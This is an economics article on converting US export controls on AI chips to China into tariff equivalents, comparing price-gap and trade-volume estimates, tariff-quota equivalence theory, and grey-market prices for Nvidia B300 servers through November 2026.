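# Estimating the tariff equivalent of export controls on AI chips

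## Tariff equivalents and the controls on AI chips

A tariff equivalent, also called an ad valorem equivalent, is the percentage tax on a good's price that would have the same effect as another kind of barrier, such as a quota or a ban. Trade economists use it to compare very different policies on one scale. The figures for US controls on AI chips bound for China vary widely. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, a working paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimated from trade flows that the controls had cut US chip exports about as much as an export tax of 4 to 7 percent would. According to Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, sellers in Shenzhen were asking as much as five or six times the US price for servers built around Nvidia's banned B300 chip, a markup equivalent to a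 tax of 400 or 500 percent.

A seemingly single policy therefore gets two ratings that differ by a factor of roughly a hundred. Part of the difficulty is that the idea of a tariff equivalent is less simple than it sounds.

### The basic definitions

Suppose a machine sells for 100 dollars in an open market and for 130 dollars in a country behind a trade barrier. A 30 percent tariff could have raised the price by the same amount, so the barrier's tariff equivalent is 30 percent. The 100 dollars is the reference price, meaning the price the buyer would have paid without the barrier, and the 30 percent difference is the price gap. Analysts cannot observe the same market with and without the barrier at once, so they take the reference price from a market where the barrier does not apply, which for AI chips usually means the United States. A good that sells for five times its reference price has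 a price gap of 400 percent, not 500 percent, because the gap includes only the amount above the reference price.

The definition doesn't specify which effect of a control the tax has to reproduce. Bonnet and colleagues use an export-tax equivalent, which is a tariff equivalent stated as a tax levied by the exporting country. They define it as the tax that would have produced the same proportional change in exports as the control. A Chinese AI company cares more about how much a control raises its costs. The denial wedge is the percentage by which a control raises the cost of a chip, or of computing, to the buyers it targets. A government that wants to slow those buyers down would most like to know this number.

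### Who sets the price and who keeps the difference

Several instruments could produce the 130-dollar price. They differ in who decides it and in where the extra 30 dollars go.

| Barrier | How the buyer's price comes about | Who keeps the extra 30 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Import tariff | The importing government picks a tax rate | The importing country's treasury |
| Export tax | The exporting government picks a tax rate | The exporting country's treasury |
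| Quota | A government fixes the amount, and buyers bid the price up until demand fits it | Whoever holds the right to ship, or a treasury that auctions the permits |
| Licence requirement | Officials rule on each application, and the price depends on how much they let through | Licence holders keep some; delay, paperwork and legal risk use up the rest |
| Ban | No legal price exists; smugglers and their customers settle on one | Smugglers and middlemen, less the cost of evasion |

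The buyer pays 130 dollars under either an export tax or a ban, but the two have different effects on everyone else. Under an export tax on chips, the US Treasury would collect the 30 dollars and Nvidia would still make sales, though fewer of them. Under a ban, Nvidia loses the sale, the Treasury collects nothing, and a dealer in Shenzhen earns the margin. A tariff equivalent measures how much the barrier raises the buyer's price, but not who gains or loses from it. The simple example also assumes that the buyer bears the whole tax. If the seller cuts its own price to keep a customer, a 30 percent tariff may raise the final price by only 20 percent.

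Licence requirements are the hardest controls to convert to a tariff equivalent, and the US chip controls are, in law, licence requirements. An exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, and BIS grants or refuses permission. If officials start from a presumption of denial, the requirement works as a ban. If they approve nearly everything, it means a few weeks' delay and some legal fees for the exporter. Bonnet and colleagues count bans and licensing requirements together in their data, and they caution that firms may react to compliance work, delay and uncertainty differently than they would to an equally costly tax. The same rule can have a tariff equivalent near zero one year and an enormous one the next, depending on how BIS handles applications.

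### Why analysts want one number

The simplest reason to express an export control as a tariff equivalent is to make the two policies comparable. A legislator choosing between them otherwise has to compare a legal text with a percentage. Bonnet and colleagues give this as their motive for the conversion, since stating a control as a tax lets them compare it with the large body of research on tariffs. One could then ask whether the ban on the B300 restricts trade more than an ordinary 25 percent duty, and by how much.

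Economists also need a tariff equivalent to include the controls in quantitative models of world trade. These models typically have a variable for the cost of moving a good from one country to another but none for a licensing policy, so the controls have to be converted into such a cost. The figure chosen can determine the result. A model would predict that Chinese companies keep buying American chips almost as before if the barrier were 5 percent, but that they give up most of those purchases or turn to domestic suppliers if it were 400 percent.

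Analysts would also like to track a control's tightness over time. Prices respond to changes in enforcement, smuggling routes and approval rates, all of which can happen while the wording of a rule stays the same. 财经杂志's *倒卖B300* (2026), an article on the resale trade in the Chinese business magazine Caijing, reports that dealers put the price of a B300 server in Shenzhen at 5.5 to 7 million yuan in April 2026, above 15 million in September and above 17 million by 10 October. The price thus reached two and a half to three times its April level in six months. This may mean that smuggling became harder, but it may also mean that Chinese demand for computing outgrew a small, fixed supply. Under a ban or a quota, the tariff equivalent rises with demand even if the rule doesn't change.

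### The controls since August 2022

Before 2022 the United States mostly restricted chip sales to named Chinese companies, especially Huawei. The controls on AI chips apply to China as a whole. In August 2022 the US government began to require licences for exports of Nvidia's A100 and H100, then its strongest AI chips, to China, Hong Kong and Russia, and it set performance thresholds that would also cover later chips of similar capability. A broader rule on 7 October 2022 brought advanced computing chips, supercomputer uses and chipmaking equipment under one set of controls, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

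Nvidia responded with chips that stayed just under the limits. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the company made the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers by slowing the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second; the Chinese firm DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. BIS closed that gap in October 2023 by judging chips on their total processing performance, a score of computing speed, and their performance density. The new rule took effect on 17 November, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, and Nvidia announced another reduced chip, the H20, the same month. Bonnet and colleagues also date the controls on high-bandwidth memory and the blacklisting of some 140 Chinese firms to this round, but the Congressional Research Service dates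 both to 2024.

The weaker chips that remained legal matter as much as the bans in measuring the controls. For most of this period, Chinese buyers who could not buy Nvidia's best chip could legally buy a weaker one, so how much they lost depended on how good the permitted chip was that year.

In the first half of 2025, the US government required a licence to export Nvidia's H20. In August it approved sales of the H20 and a comparable AMD chip in return for 15 percent of the proceeds, an arrangement economically close to an export tax. The Congressional Research Service noted that the US Constitution prohibits federal taxes on exports and that a separate statute bars BIS from charging licence fees, but it left open whether either prohibition applied.

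The United States next eased its controls on the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) traces the change to an announcement by President Trump on 8 December 2025. The rule, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on 15 January 2026. It moved chips with a processing score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters must certify, among other things, that their shipments of a product to China and Macau will not exceed half of their shipments to US customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they leave. More powerful chips, including the B300, stayed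 under the presumption of denial.

On the same day as the licensing rule, the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* imposed a 25 percent import duty on certain advanced chips, with exemptions for most domestic uses, from data centres to start-ups. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* explains that this leaves the duty on chips that importers do not intend for use in the United States. H200s for China fit that description, since the licensing rule favours only exports that leave from US soil after testing there. The proclamation also rules out drawback, the refund that importers can normally claim when goods are re-exported. An H200 on its way to China in early 2026 therefore faced a licence requirement, a volume cap and a duty, of which only the duty was set as a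 percentage.

Approvals far exceeded deliveries. Companies sought permission to send 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), which draws on records that a congressional committee released in November. The entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, a senior US commerce official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent had received about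 10,000 H200s each by 19 August, together about 2 percent of the approved total.

Beijing caused much of the shortfall. China had already raised security concerns about the H20 in 2025 and, according to the Congressional Research Service, "effectively blacklisted" another Nvidia chip designed for its market. It issued import licences for the H200 case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's US-approved allowance, perhaps 100,000 chips each, had to stay outside the mainland. Writing in September, Fadilpasic (2026), in *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch*, describes a stricter arrangement in which companies may use the chips only in Hong Kong. On either account, a price gap for the H200 on the mainland reflects both governments' policies, so attributing all of it to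 US policy would overstate the effect of the US control. A price gap for the B300 is easier to attribute to the US control, because Washington has not licensed that chip.

The latest change concerns chips that never enter China. Chinese companies had been using restricted chips without importing them, by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security press release of 15 November, presents the new rule as a way to stop companies from circumventing the existing restrictions like this. Morrison Foerster's client guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the details. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to supply more than 12 million points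 of total processing performance to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. That is about 570 chips at the 21,000-point ceiling for licensable chips. Data centres that already supplied such customers on that scale have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. The rule also extends licence requirements to chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but excludes many US-owned buyers there.

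*US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that within a week, sellers were offering thousands of B300s meant for data centres serving Chinese customers, and rental prices for computing had dipped. The price gap may therefore overstate the control's cost to Chinese companies. If the rule raises what they pay for computing and lowers B300 prices elsewhere, both changes widen the gap, but only the first is a cost to them.

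### From prices or from quantities

One way to estimate a tariff equivalent is to compare the price that buyers behind the trade barrier pay with a reference price for the same good, and treat the percentage gap as the tax. The method needs little theory and works for a single product, so it suits a ban on particular chips. But it requires prices actually paid for identical goods. For a banned chip, the only Chinese prices come from the grey market, where controlled chips are resold outside the channels authorised by the manufacturer or the US government. A grey-market quote may never lead to a sale, and a smuggled server may lack the warranty and support that the US price includes.

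The alternative method starts from trade volumes. A barrier that works like a tax should reduce exports, so the analyst estimates how much trade the control removed, usually by comparison with trade it did not cover, such as sales of the same products to other countries. The analyst then calculates what tax would have removed as much, using the trade elasticity, which is the percentage fall in trade caused by a one percent rise in its cost. If exports fall by 5 percent for every one percent of added cost, a control that removed 20 percent of exports was equivalent to a tax of about 4 percent. Customs records cover whole countries and, unlike dealers' quotes, log transactions that took place. But their product categories are broad, and Bonnet and colleagues had to take their elasticity from research on manufactured goods in general, where trade barriers rarely come close to a ban.

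## When a ban can be expressed as a tariff

Comparing prices or trade volumes to estimate a tariff equivalent assumes that some tax would have had the same effect as the control. Economists call this the equivalence of tariffs and quotas. Jagdish Bhagwati worked out its conditions in 1965, and much of the later literature is about how it fails. Okawa's *On the Equivalence of Tariffs and Quotas* treats it as common knowledge that the two policies are equivalent if the import market is perfectly competitive, but not if it contains a monopoly. A ban is a quota of zero, so the result applies to AI chips only to the extent that their market meets the conditions for equivalence.

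### The argument under perfect competition

Suppose many foreign firms offer a machine at 100 dollars, and buyers in one country purchase 1,000 of them a year. Every extra dollar on the price reduces purchases by ten machines, so these buyers would purchase none at 200 dollars. A 30 percent tariff raises the price to 130 dollars and reduces purchases to 700. If a quota of 700 replaces the tariff, buyers still want 1,000 machines at 100 dollars, so they outbid one another until the price reaches 130 dollars, where they want exactly 700. The quota and the tariff lead to the same price and the same quantity.

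The 130 dollars is the quota's virtual price, the price at which buyers would freely choose the quantity that the quota allows. Dividing it by the reference price and subtracting one gives the tariff equivalent, here 30 percent. An analyst who knows the demand curve can use it to find the virtual price from the quantity, even where nobody can observe a market price.

The argument assumes that sellers compete, so none of them can set the price, and that the right to import goes to whoever will pay most for it. It also assumes that demand has not changed since the government fixed the quota and that the machines are all alike. The two policies are equally costly only if the extra 30 dollars per machine also goes to the same party under both, for instance because the government auctions the permits.

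### The tariff equivalent of a complete ban

A complete ban allows no purchases, so its virtual price is the price at which the last buyer stops buying. In the example, that price is 200 dollars, and the ban's tariff equivalent is 100 percent. The example uses a straight-line demand curve, but many trade models use a constant-elasticity curve instead. On that curve, a one percent rise in price reduces purchases by the same percentage at every price. If that percentage is one, buyers always spend the same total amount. The two curves are almost identical near the free-trade price but separate quickly away from it.

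| Machines allowed, out of 1,000 | Tariff equivalent, straight-line demand | Tariff equivalent, constant elasticity of one |
|---|---|---|
| 700 | 30% | 43% |
| 200 | 80% | 400% |
| 10 | 99% | 9,900% |
| 0 | 100% | No finite rate |

If demand has constant elasticity, somebody will buy at any price, so no finite tariff reduces purchases to zero and the tariff equivalent of a complete ban is infinite. If demand is linear, the tariff equivalent is finite and may be ordinary in size. Data from normal trading can't show which curve is right, because purchases in normal trading are far above zero. For a near-total ban, the analyst's choice of curve can therefore affect the estimate more than anything in the data.

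The tariff equivalent of a ban on AI chips is probably finite, because Chinese companies can instead buy domestic chips, use older Nvidia models or rent computing power abroad. If one of these options provided the same computing at two and a half times the cost, nobody would pay more than two and a half times the reference price for the banned chip, so the tariff equivalent of even a perfect ban would be at most 150 percent. This limit rises as the alternatives become scarcer or worse.

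### A ban that leaks

Smuggling creates a market price for banned hardware. That price includes the reference price, the cost of evading the ban and, in some cases, a scarcity rent, which is profit that exists only because little hardware gets through.

Suppose the authorities seize one smuggled machine in five. A smuggler then has to buy five machines to sell four, which raises the cost of each delivered machine from 100 to 125 dollars. Freight, shell companies and bribes add another 15 dollars, bringing it to 140. If smugglers can bring in any number of machines at this cost, competition holds the price at 140 dollars, and buyers on the straight-line demand curve take 600 machines. The ban then works much like a 40 percent tariff, and an increase in demand brings in more machines at the same price.

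If smugglers can move only 200 machines, buyers bid the price up to 180 dollars. The 80 percent price gap now consists of 40 dollars of evasion cost and 40 dollars of scarcity rent, and the ban works like a quota. An increase in demand raises the price but doesn't bring in more machines. A grey-market quote alone isn't enough to tell whether the ban is working like a tariff or a quota. Knowing how many machines get through would help. If price and quantity rise together, demand has probably grown, but if the price rises while the quantity falls, enforcement has probably become tougher.

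### Where AI chips break the premises

Nvidia sets its own prices. Its gross margin was 75 percent in the quarter to 26 July 2026, according to its quarterly filing (Nvidia, 2026), so it spent an average of 25 cents producing each dollar of sales. A chip with that margin might cost 25 dollars to make and sell for 100. If demand is a straight line and 100 dollars is the most profitable price, sales would stop at 175 dollars, because a monopolist facing such a curve charges the midpoint between its cost and the price at which sales stop.

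A quota that cut sales of this chip by 30 percent would raise its price to 122.50 dollars. A tax would have to be 180 percent to cut sales by the same amount. The seller would absorb most of the tax by lowering its own price to 43.75 dollars to keep customers, and the tax would bring the buyer's price back up to 122.50. An analyst who measured the price gap would therefore correctly report 22.5 percent, while one who calculated the tax needed to reduce sales by as much would correctly report 180 percent. If demand had constant elasticity, the monopolist would pass on the whole tax and the two answers would agree, so how much monopoly weakens the equivalence also depends on the shape of the demand curve.

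Bhagwati's counterexample was a monopolist inside the importing country. Under a tariff, such a producer can't charge more than the foreign price plus the duty without losing customers to imports. A quota that admits the same volume removes this ceiling, so the domestic price goes higher. Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers may benefit from US controls in this way, because an effective ban removes Nvidia as a competitor, whereas a tax would only raise the price of its chips to a known level.

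The equivalence can fail even without a monopoly. Kreinin (1970), in *More On The Equivalence Of Tariffs And Quotas*, argued that tariffs and quotas give different results once demand changes, and that economists had missed this because they compared the two policies at a single moment. If demand for the machine in the competitive example doubles at every price, purchases under the 30 percent tariff rise from 700 to 1,400 and the price stays at 130 dollars. Under the quota, purchases stay at 700 and the price rises to 165 dollars, so the tariff equivalent goes from 30 to 65 percent although the government has changed nothing. Doubling is realistic for AI chips, since Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose 117 percent in the year to July 2026. An estimate of the chip controls' tariff equivalent therefore needs to state the date it applies to.

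A quota has a single virtual price only if the permits, or the goods, can move to the buyers who value them most. Licences can prevent this by limiting who may buy. Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). A start-up outside that group may value an extra chip far more than ByteDance does but have no lawful way to buy one. In that case, the same control has a small denial wedge for some companies and a very large one for others.

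The allocation of permits can also change the market price. Sweeney, Tower and Willett (1977) studied an importing country with a domestic monopolist and compared policies that left the monopolist with the same market share. They found that giving the monopolist the import licences or the tariff revenue could raise or lower both the price to consumers and the welfare cost of protection.

Finally, export controls can change the mix of chips a country imports in ways that a uniform percentage tariff would not. *Monopoly Power in Domestic Production, Smuggling, and the Non-Equivalence* lists the quality and mix of imports among the things that tariffs and quotas affect differently, along with rent-seeking, uncertainty and retaliation. Hiding a server costs about the same whatever chips are inside, so smugglers have a reason to concentrate on the most powerful ones. For example, an evasion cost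 of 40 dollars adds 40 percent to the cost of a 100-dollar machine but only 10 percent to that of a 400-dollar one. The legal thresholds, meanwhile, push lawful trade towards less powerful chips like the H20.

### The 25 percent charge on licensed H200s

Licensed H200 sales seem easy to express as a tariff, since the US government already charges a percentage on them. President Trump announced the charge in December 2025 as a fee for the government, according to JD Supra, but legally it is the import duty of January 2026. The White House proclamation applies the duty to chips in two narrow performance ranges. The H200 fits the first, which covers processing scores between 14,000 and 17,500 and memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X fits the second, which covers scores between 20,800 and 21,100 and bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second.

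TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the 25 percent duty applies to sales to China only because licensed chips must first enter the United States for testing. Nvidia confirms that the duty is due when the chips arrive there. The government's earlier 15 percent share of H20 sales had a weaker legal basis. According to Fortune (2025), Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the government had expressed an "expectation" of the money but had published no regulation requiring it.

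Nvidia told investors that it had been "unable to pass along any of the tariff" on the H200 to customers and did not expect to. If so, the 25 percent duty added nothing to what licensed buyers paid, and the chip's tariff equivalent is not 25 percent. A monopolist might choose to absorb most of the duty. In the example with the 75 percent margin, a 25 percent tax would raise the buyer's price only from 100 to about 103 dollars. But Nvidia also reported that demand for the H200 had diminished and that the Chinese government was restricting sales, and either could have weakened its bargaining position.

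The tariff equivalent can also be well above 25 percent, because licences limit the quantity. In the competitive example, if licences admit 200 machines, buyers would bid 180 dollars for each, which is 80 dollars above the price without controls. The tariff equivalent is then 80 percent with or without a duty of 25 dollars per machine, because the duty comes out of the 80-dollar gap. The Treasury takes 25 dollars, and the seller, the licensed buyers or resellers share the other 55. The duty would determine the price only if there were enough licences for buyers to get every machine they wanted at 125 dollars. If the seller charges licensed customers its normal price, those customers keep the scarcity rent and their invoices show no price gap, while companies without a licensed supply face the full 80 percent.

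The US volume cap makes rationing more likely over time. The Bureau of Industry and Security ties the cap to the total number of H200s that US customers have received since the chip went on sale, and Nvidia now sells mostly newer Blackwell chips. Unless US customers go back to buying H200s, the cap will hardly grow, however much Chinese demand grows.

Beijing's limit has so far been tighter. Nvidia sold 2.4 billion dollars' worth of licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped shipping them to China, AsiaOne reports. Kress, by then interim chief executive, gave no reason. Some 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for import approval in early November, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). If that count is right, most of those chips can't be licensed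 sales that Nvidia booked in the two quarters to October. Those sales came to less than 3.3 billion dollars, or less than 5,500 dollars for each of 600,000 chips, whereas a university procurement notice in October listed H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, more than ten times as much, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026).

Two taxes on the same good add up, but when two quotas apply, only the tighter one limits the quantity, and abolishing the looser one changes nothing. As long as Beijing admits fewer H200s than Washington licenses, a small change in the number of US licences would not change the mainland price. US policy still affects that price indirectly, because the ban on better chips sends more buyers to the H200.

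### A simulation of a ban and an export tax

Funke and Wende (2023), in *Modeling Semiconductor Export Restrictions and the US-China Trade Conflict*, compared the two instruments in a model with three regions (the United States, China and the rest of the world) and five industries, two of which make semiconductors. In the model, buyers can easily replace one lower-grade chip with another, but cutting-edge chips are hard to replace. They represented export controls as a ban on a share of chip varieties and tracked the effects over time.

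In the model, a US ban on 80 percent of its semiconductor varieties lowers Chinese GDP by just over 0.6 percent, and a ban on 50 percent lowers it by about 0.3 percent. If the rest of the world joins the ban and it covers 80 percent of all foreign cutting-edge varieties, the loss in the year after introduction is almost 1.1 percent. Much of a control's effect therefore depends on whether other countries replace the lost US supply.

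For the comparison, Funke and Wende replaced the rest of the world's ban with an export tax of 400 percent. They kept the US ban because the US Constitution bars export taxes. The 400 percent rate is based on a buyer with a fixed budget. A tax at that rate makes a chip five times as expensive, so the buyer can afford a fifth as many, a fall of 80 percent. The same calculation gives the 400 percent for constant elasticity in the table above. Funke and Wende used no grey-market prices, so the rate's similarity to the price gap for smuggled B300 servers is a coincidence.

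In Funke and Wende's simulation, China's GDP falls by about as much under the ban as under the tax, but for different reasons. The ban removes most varieties of chip from the Chinese market, and the remaining exporters sell much more than before. China loses because its companies must make do with fewer kinds of chip. The tax leaves every variety on sale but sharply reduces each exporter's revenue, and China loses because the tax revenue goes to foreign treasuries.

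That result depends on the model's parameters and isn't guaranteed elsewhere. According to the paper, the loss from missing varieties grows as chips become harder to replace, so a ban on chips with no close substitute could cost China more than the supposedly equivalent tax. The actual controls also remove the strongest chips and leave weaker ones, whereas the model removes varieties from a set of equally good ones. This could make the loss larger than the share of banned products suggests. The simulation supports using a tax as a rough stand-in for a ban to estimate the effect on Chinese GDP, but it gives much less support for using one to estimate who pays or which companies lose sales.

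### Price, quantity and welfare

A tariff equivalent calculated from a price gap shows how much more some buyers paid, or would have had to pay. The analyst needs the demand curve to work out from this how many chips China did without, and also to infer a price change from a tariff equivalent based on lost trade. The two rates agree only if the analyst has the right curve and the seller would have passed on the whole tax. In the monopoly example, the same quota had a rate of 22.5 percent by its price gap and 180 percent by its effect on sales.

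Measuring the effect on welfare requires still more information. In the leaky ban where smugglers deliver 200 machines at 180 dollars, an export tax of 80 percent would leave buyers equally badly off, since they would get the same number of machines at the same price. The exporting country's treasury would collect 16,000 dollars from the tax. Under the ban it collects nothing, while smugglers spend 8,000 dollars evading the authorities and keep the other 8,000 as profit. This difference doesn't matter to a government that cares only about denying computing to its rival, but anyone assessing what the policy costs the United States has to account for it.

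A tariff equivalent that matches today's price and quantity may still fail to predict the effects of the next policy change. Hansen and Sala (2013), in *On the Equivalence of Tariffs and Quotas for Customs Unions*, point out that a quota with a valid tariff equivalent can still affect welfare differently from the tariff when governments reform trade barriers piecemeal. If China cut its own taxes on imported servers, for example, purchases would rise under a US export tax, but under a binding quota they would stay fixed and the tax saving would become scarcity rent.

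The Joint Research Centre's figure of 4 to 7 percent refers to quantity, so Chinese companies did not necessarily pay 4 to 7 percent more for AI chips. We also can't tell how many chips China went without from the grey-market quotes, which are only prices.

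## Measuring the price gap for banned chips

Applying the price-gap method to banned chips takes only a grey-market quote, a reference price and a simple formula:

price gap = (price inside ÷ reference price) − 1

The harder part is interpreting the result. Alan Deardorff and Robert Stern point out in *Measurement of Nontariff Barriers* (1998) that a price gap includes the effects of every barrier in the market, whichever government is responsible. It also includes ordinary costs unrelated to barriers. In a 2006 survey of the methods for the OECD, Michael Ferrantino used the word "handicraft" for studies that take one product at a time and remove those costs by hand.

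### Corrections to the raw gap

Even without a barrier, a machine costs more in a distant country than at the factory gate. The buyer pays for freight and insurance, local taxes and the normal margin of a local dealer. The analyst adds these to the reference price before dividing:

price gap = price inside ÷ [(reference price + freight) × (1 + tax rate) × (1 + dealer margin)] − 1

Suppose again that a machine costs 100 dollars in an open market and 130 dollars behind a barrier. If freight is 2 dollars, the tax rate 13 percent and the normal dealer margin 5 percent, the machine would cost about 121 dollars without the barrier. The corrected gap is 7 percent instead of 30. If the machine sells for 500 dollars, the same corrections reduce the gap from 400 to 313 percent. Corrections that almost eliminate a small gap can therefore leave most of a large one.

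For servers entering China, the biggest of these items is probably value-added tax. The rate on ordinary goods imported from Hong Kong to the mainland is 13 percent, according to 财经杂志. A registered business can usually deduct this from the tax it owes on its own sales. Some grey-market prices include the tax, but for most quotes it is unclear whether they do.

The gap needs a correction in the other direction for quality, because Nvidia doesn't service or support smuggled systems. If support is worth 10 percent of a 550,000-dollar server, the right reference price for an unsupported one is 495,000 dollars. A Chinese price of 3.2 million dollars then implies a gap of about 546 percent instead of 482. The hardware may also differ, since buyers can't assume that a machine is factory-new. Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), a field report by a computer hardware outlet, describes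 Chinese repair shops that salvage parts from dead boards and modify graphics cards to hold more memory than Nvidia's own versions.

### Prices from mid-2025 to November 2026

Nearly all the published prices are for a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. The oldest figure is for racks of eight B200s, the B300's predecessor. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that these racks sold in China for about 50 percent more than similar machines in the United States.

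Reuters published the first million-dollar price for a B300 server in April 2026. Its report, carried by The Standard as *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, put the Chinese price at about 7 million yuan, up from about 4 million in late 2025, while the US price rose from around $500,000 to $550,000. In June, Chinese traders told the Financial Times that the price had more than doubled from 4 million yuan in six months, according to TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026). The same week, 快科技's *对华禁售有钱也能买到* (2026), a Chinese technology news item, gave a price above 8 million yuan.

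The most recent price quotes come from a Washington Post reporter who visited the Shenzhen electronics market in November. Vendors asked $3 million to $3.4 million for a server, up from $2 million two months earlier, according to the summary in *Banned Nvidia Chips Are Still on Sale in Shenzhen* (Shalev, 2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution put the US price at $500,000 to $600,000. About two weeks before, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) had given a price of $2.8 million.

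The table converts yuan at about 7 to the dollar until June and 6.71 from August, the rate the Caijing article uses. For sources that don't give a US price, the table uses $550,000.

| Date | Price in China | US reference price | Price gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | About 4m yuan ($570,000) | $500,000 | 14% | The Standard |
| April 2026 | About 7m yuan ($1m) | $550,000 | 82% | The Standard |
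| June 2026 | Above 8m yuan ($1.1m) | $400,000 | 175% | 快科技 |
| Early August, for delivery in 8 to 12 weeks | $1.35m | $550,000 | 145% | 财经杂志 |
| 8 September, for delivery in 4 to 8 weeks | 10.3m yuan ($1.53m), tax included | $550,000 | About 180% | 财经杂志 |
| September, immediate delivery | Above 15m yuan ($2.24m) | $550,000 | Above 300% | 财经杂志 |
| Late September | $2m | $500,000 to $600,000 | 233% to 300% | Shalev |
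| 10 October, immediate delivery | Above 17m yuan ($2.53m) | $550,000 | Above 360% | 财经杂志 |
| Early November | $2.8m | $550,000 | About 410% | Downing |
| 25 November | $3m to $3.4m | $500,000 to $600,000 | 400% to 580% | Shalev |

The low end of the November range compares the lowest Chinese quote with the highest US price, and the high end compares the highest Chinese quote with the lowest US price. Much of the range's width therefore comes from uncertainty about the US price. The June gap also depends on the US price used. It was 175 percent with the $400,000 price in the Chinese news item, but 100 percent with Reuters' $550,000. The US prices may differ partly because they are for different products, since Nvidia sells its own DGX B300 system while partners such as Supermicro build servers around the same chips.

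Despite these differences, the sources agree on the direction and roughly on the size of the increase. The Washington Post's late-September price of $2 million is within about 10 percent of the yuan price that dealers in Caijing's report were asking that month. In one year, the gap grew from an amount that taxes and freight could explain to several times the value of the server.

### Asking prices and actual sales

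Most of the figures above are asking prices, and many offers in this market never lead to a sale. 财经杂志 followed a middleman, Zhou Zijie, who spent two months in Shenzhen looking for a B300 server without closing a deal. One night Zhou joined 40 or 50 people outside a hotel where some server owners were said to be staying, and found that everyone there was a middleman too. A would-be customer sent Zhou a fake screenshot of large bank transactions. When several middlemen repeat one owner's price, a journalist may count a single offer several times.

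Even a genuine offer can have conditions that the quoted price leaves out. One owner agreed to sell Zhou's side a server for immediate delivery only if the buyer also signed contracts for eight more to arrive later, and Zhou declined. A single server would therefore have cost more than the quote, if the owner would have sold one at all.

Prices for later delivery are much lower, but they may not show what Chinese companies really pay, because sellers can profit by breaking the contracts. A contract dated 8 September set a price of 10.3 million yuan with delivery in four to eight weeks, when dealers wanted over 15 million for a server available immediately. If the seller sold the servers to somebody else, it owed the buyer a refund with interest and a penalty of 30 percent of the contract value. A seller who paid the penalty of about 3.1 million yuan and resold the server for 15 million would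 make 1.6 million more than by honouring the contract. Zhou claims that all the B300s available for immediate delivery had reached the market through defaults like this. A buyer who signs at 10.3 million yuan may therefore get only a claim to compensation, which may be hard to collect on goods that have passed through front companies.

The price that a buyer could rely on was thus probably above the contract price. Judging by rents, though, it may have been below the spot quotes. According to The Standard, rents in China had risen by April to as much as 190,000 yuan a month on one-year contracts, presumably for a whole server. At that rent, a server bought for 7 million yuan would take about three years to pay for itself, before electricity and staff. One bought for 17 million yuan would take seven and a half years, by which time it would be obsolete. Unless rents have risen a lot since April,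 few companies can be buying servers at October prices to rent them out. Buyers who need the chips for their own models may be willing to pay more.

The volume of trade is also unclear. In 2025, Gamers Nexus described the black market for AI chips as "worth billions of dollars a year". At the late-2025 price, a billion dollars would buy about 1,750 B300 servers, or 14,000 chips, though the estimate covers other hardware too. Nvidia, which has a reason to play smuggling down, called it "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. If few servers change hands, the latest price reflects only what the most eager buyers will pay. The latest price is also a poor guide to what Chinese companies paid for the banned servers they already own, since anyone who bought in late 2025 paid about a quarter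 of the October price.

### The US price as a reference

The current US price is probably lower than what Chinese companies would pay without the controls. Nvidia's customers can't order as many servers as they want at 550,000 dollars. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said demand far exceeded supply, according to Stan. Without the controls, Chinese companies would compete for the same supply, which would lengthen waiting times or push up the price.

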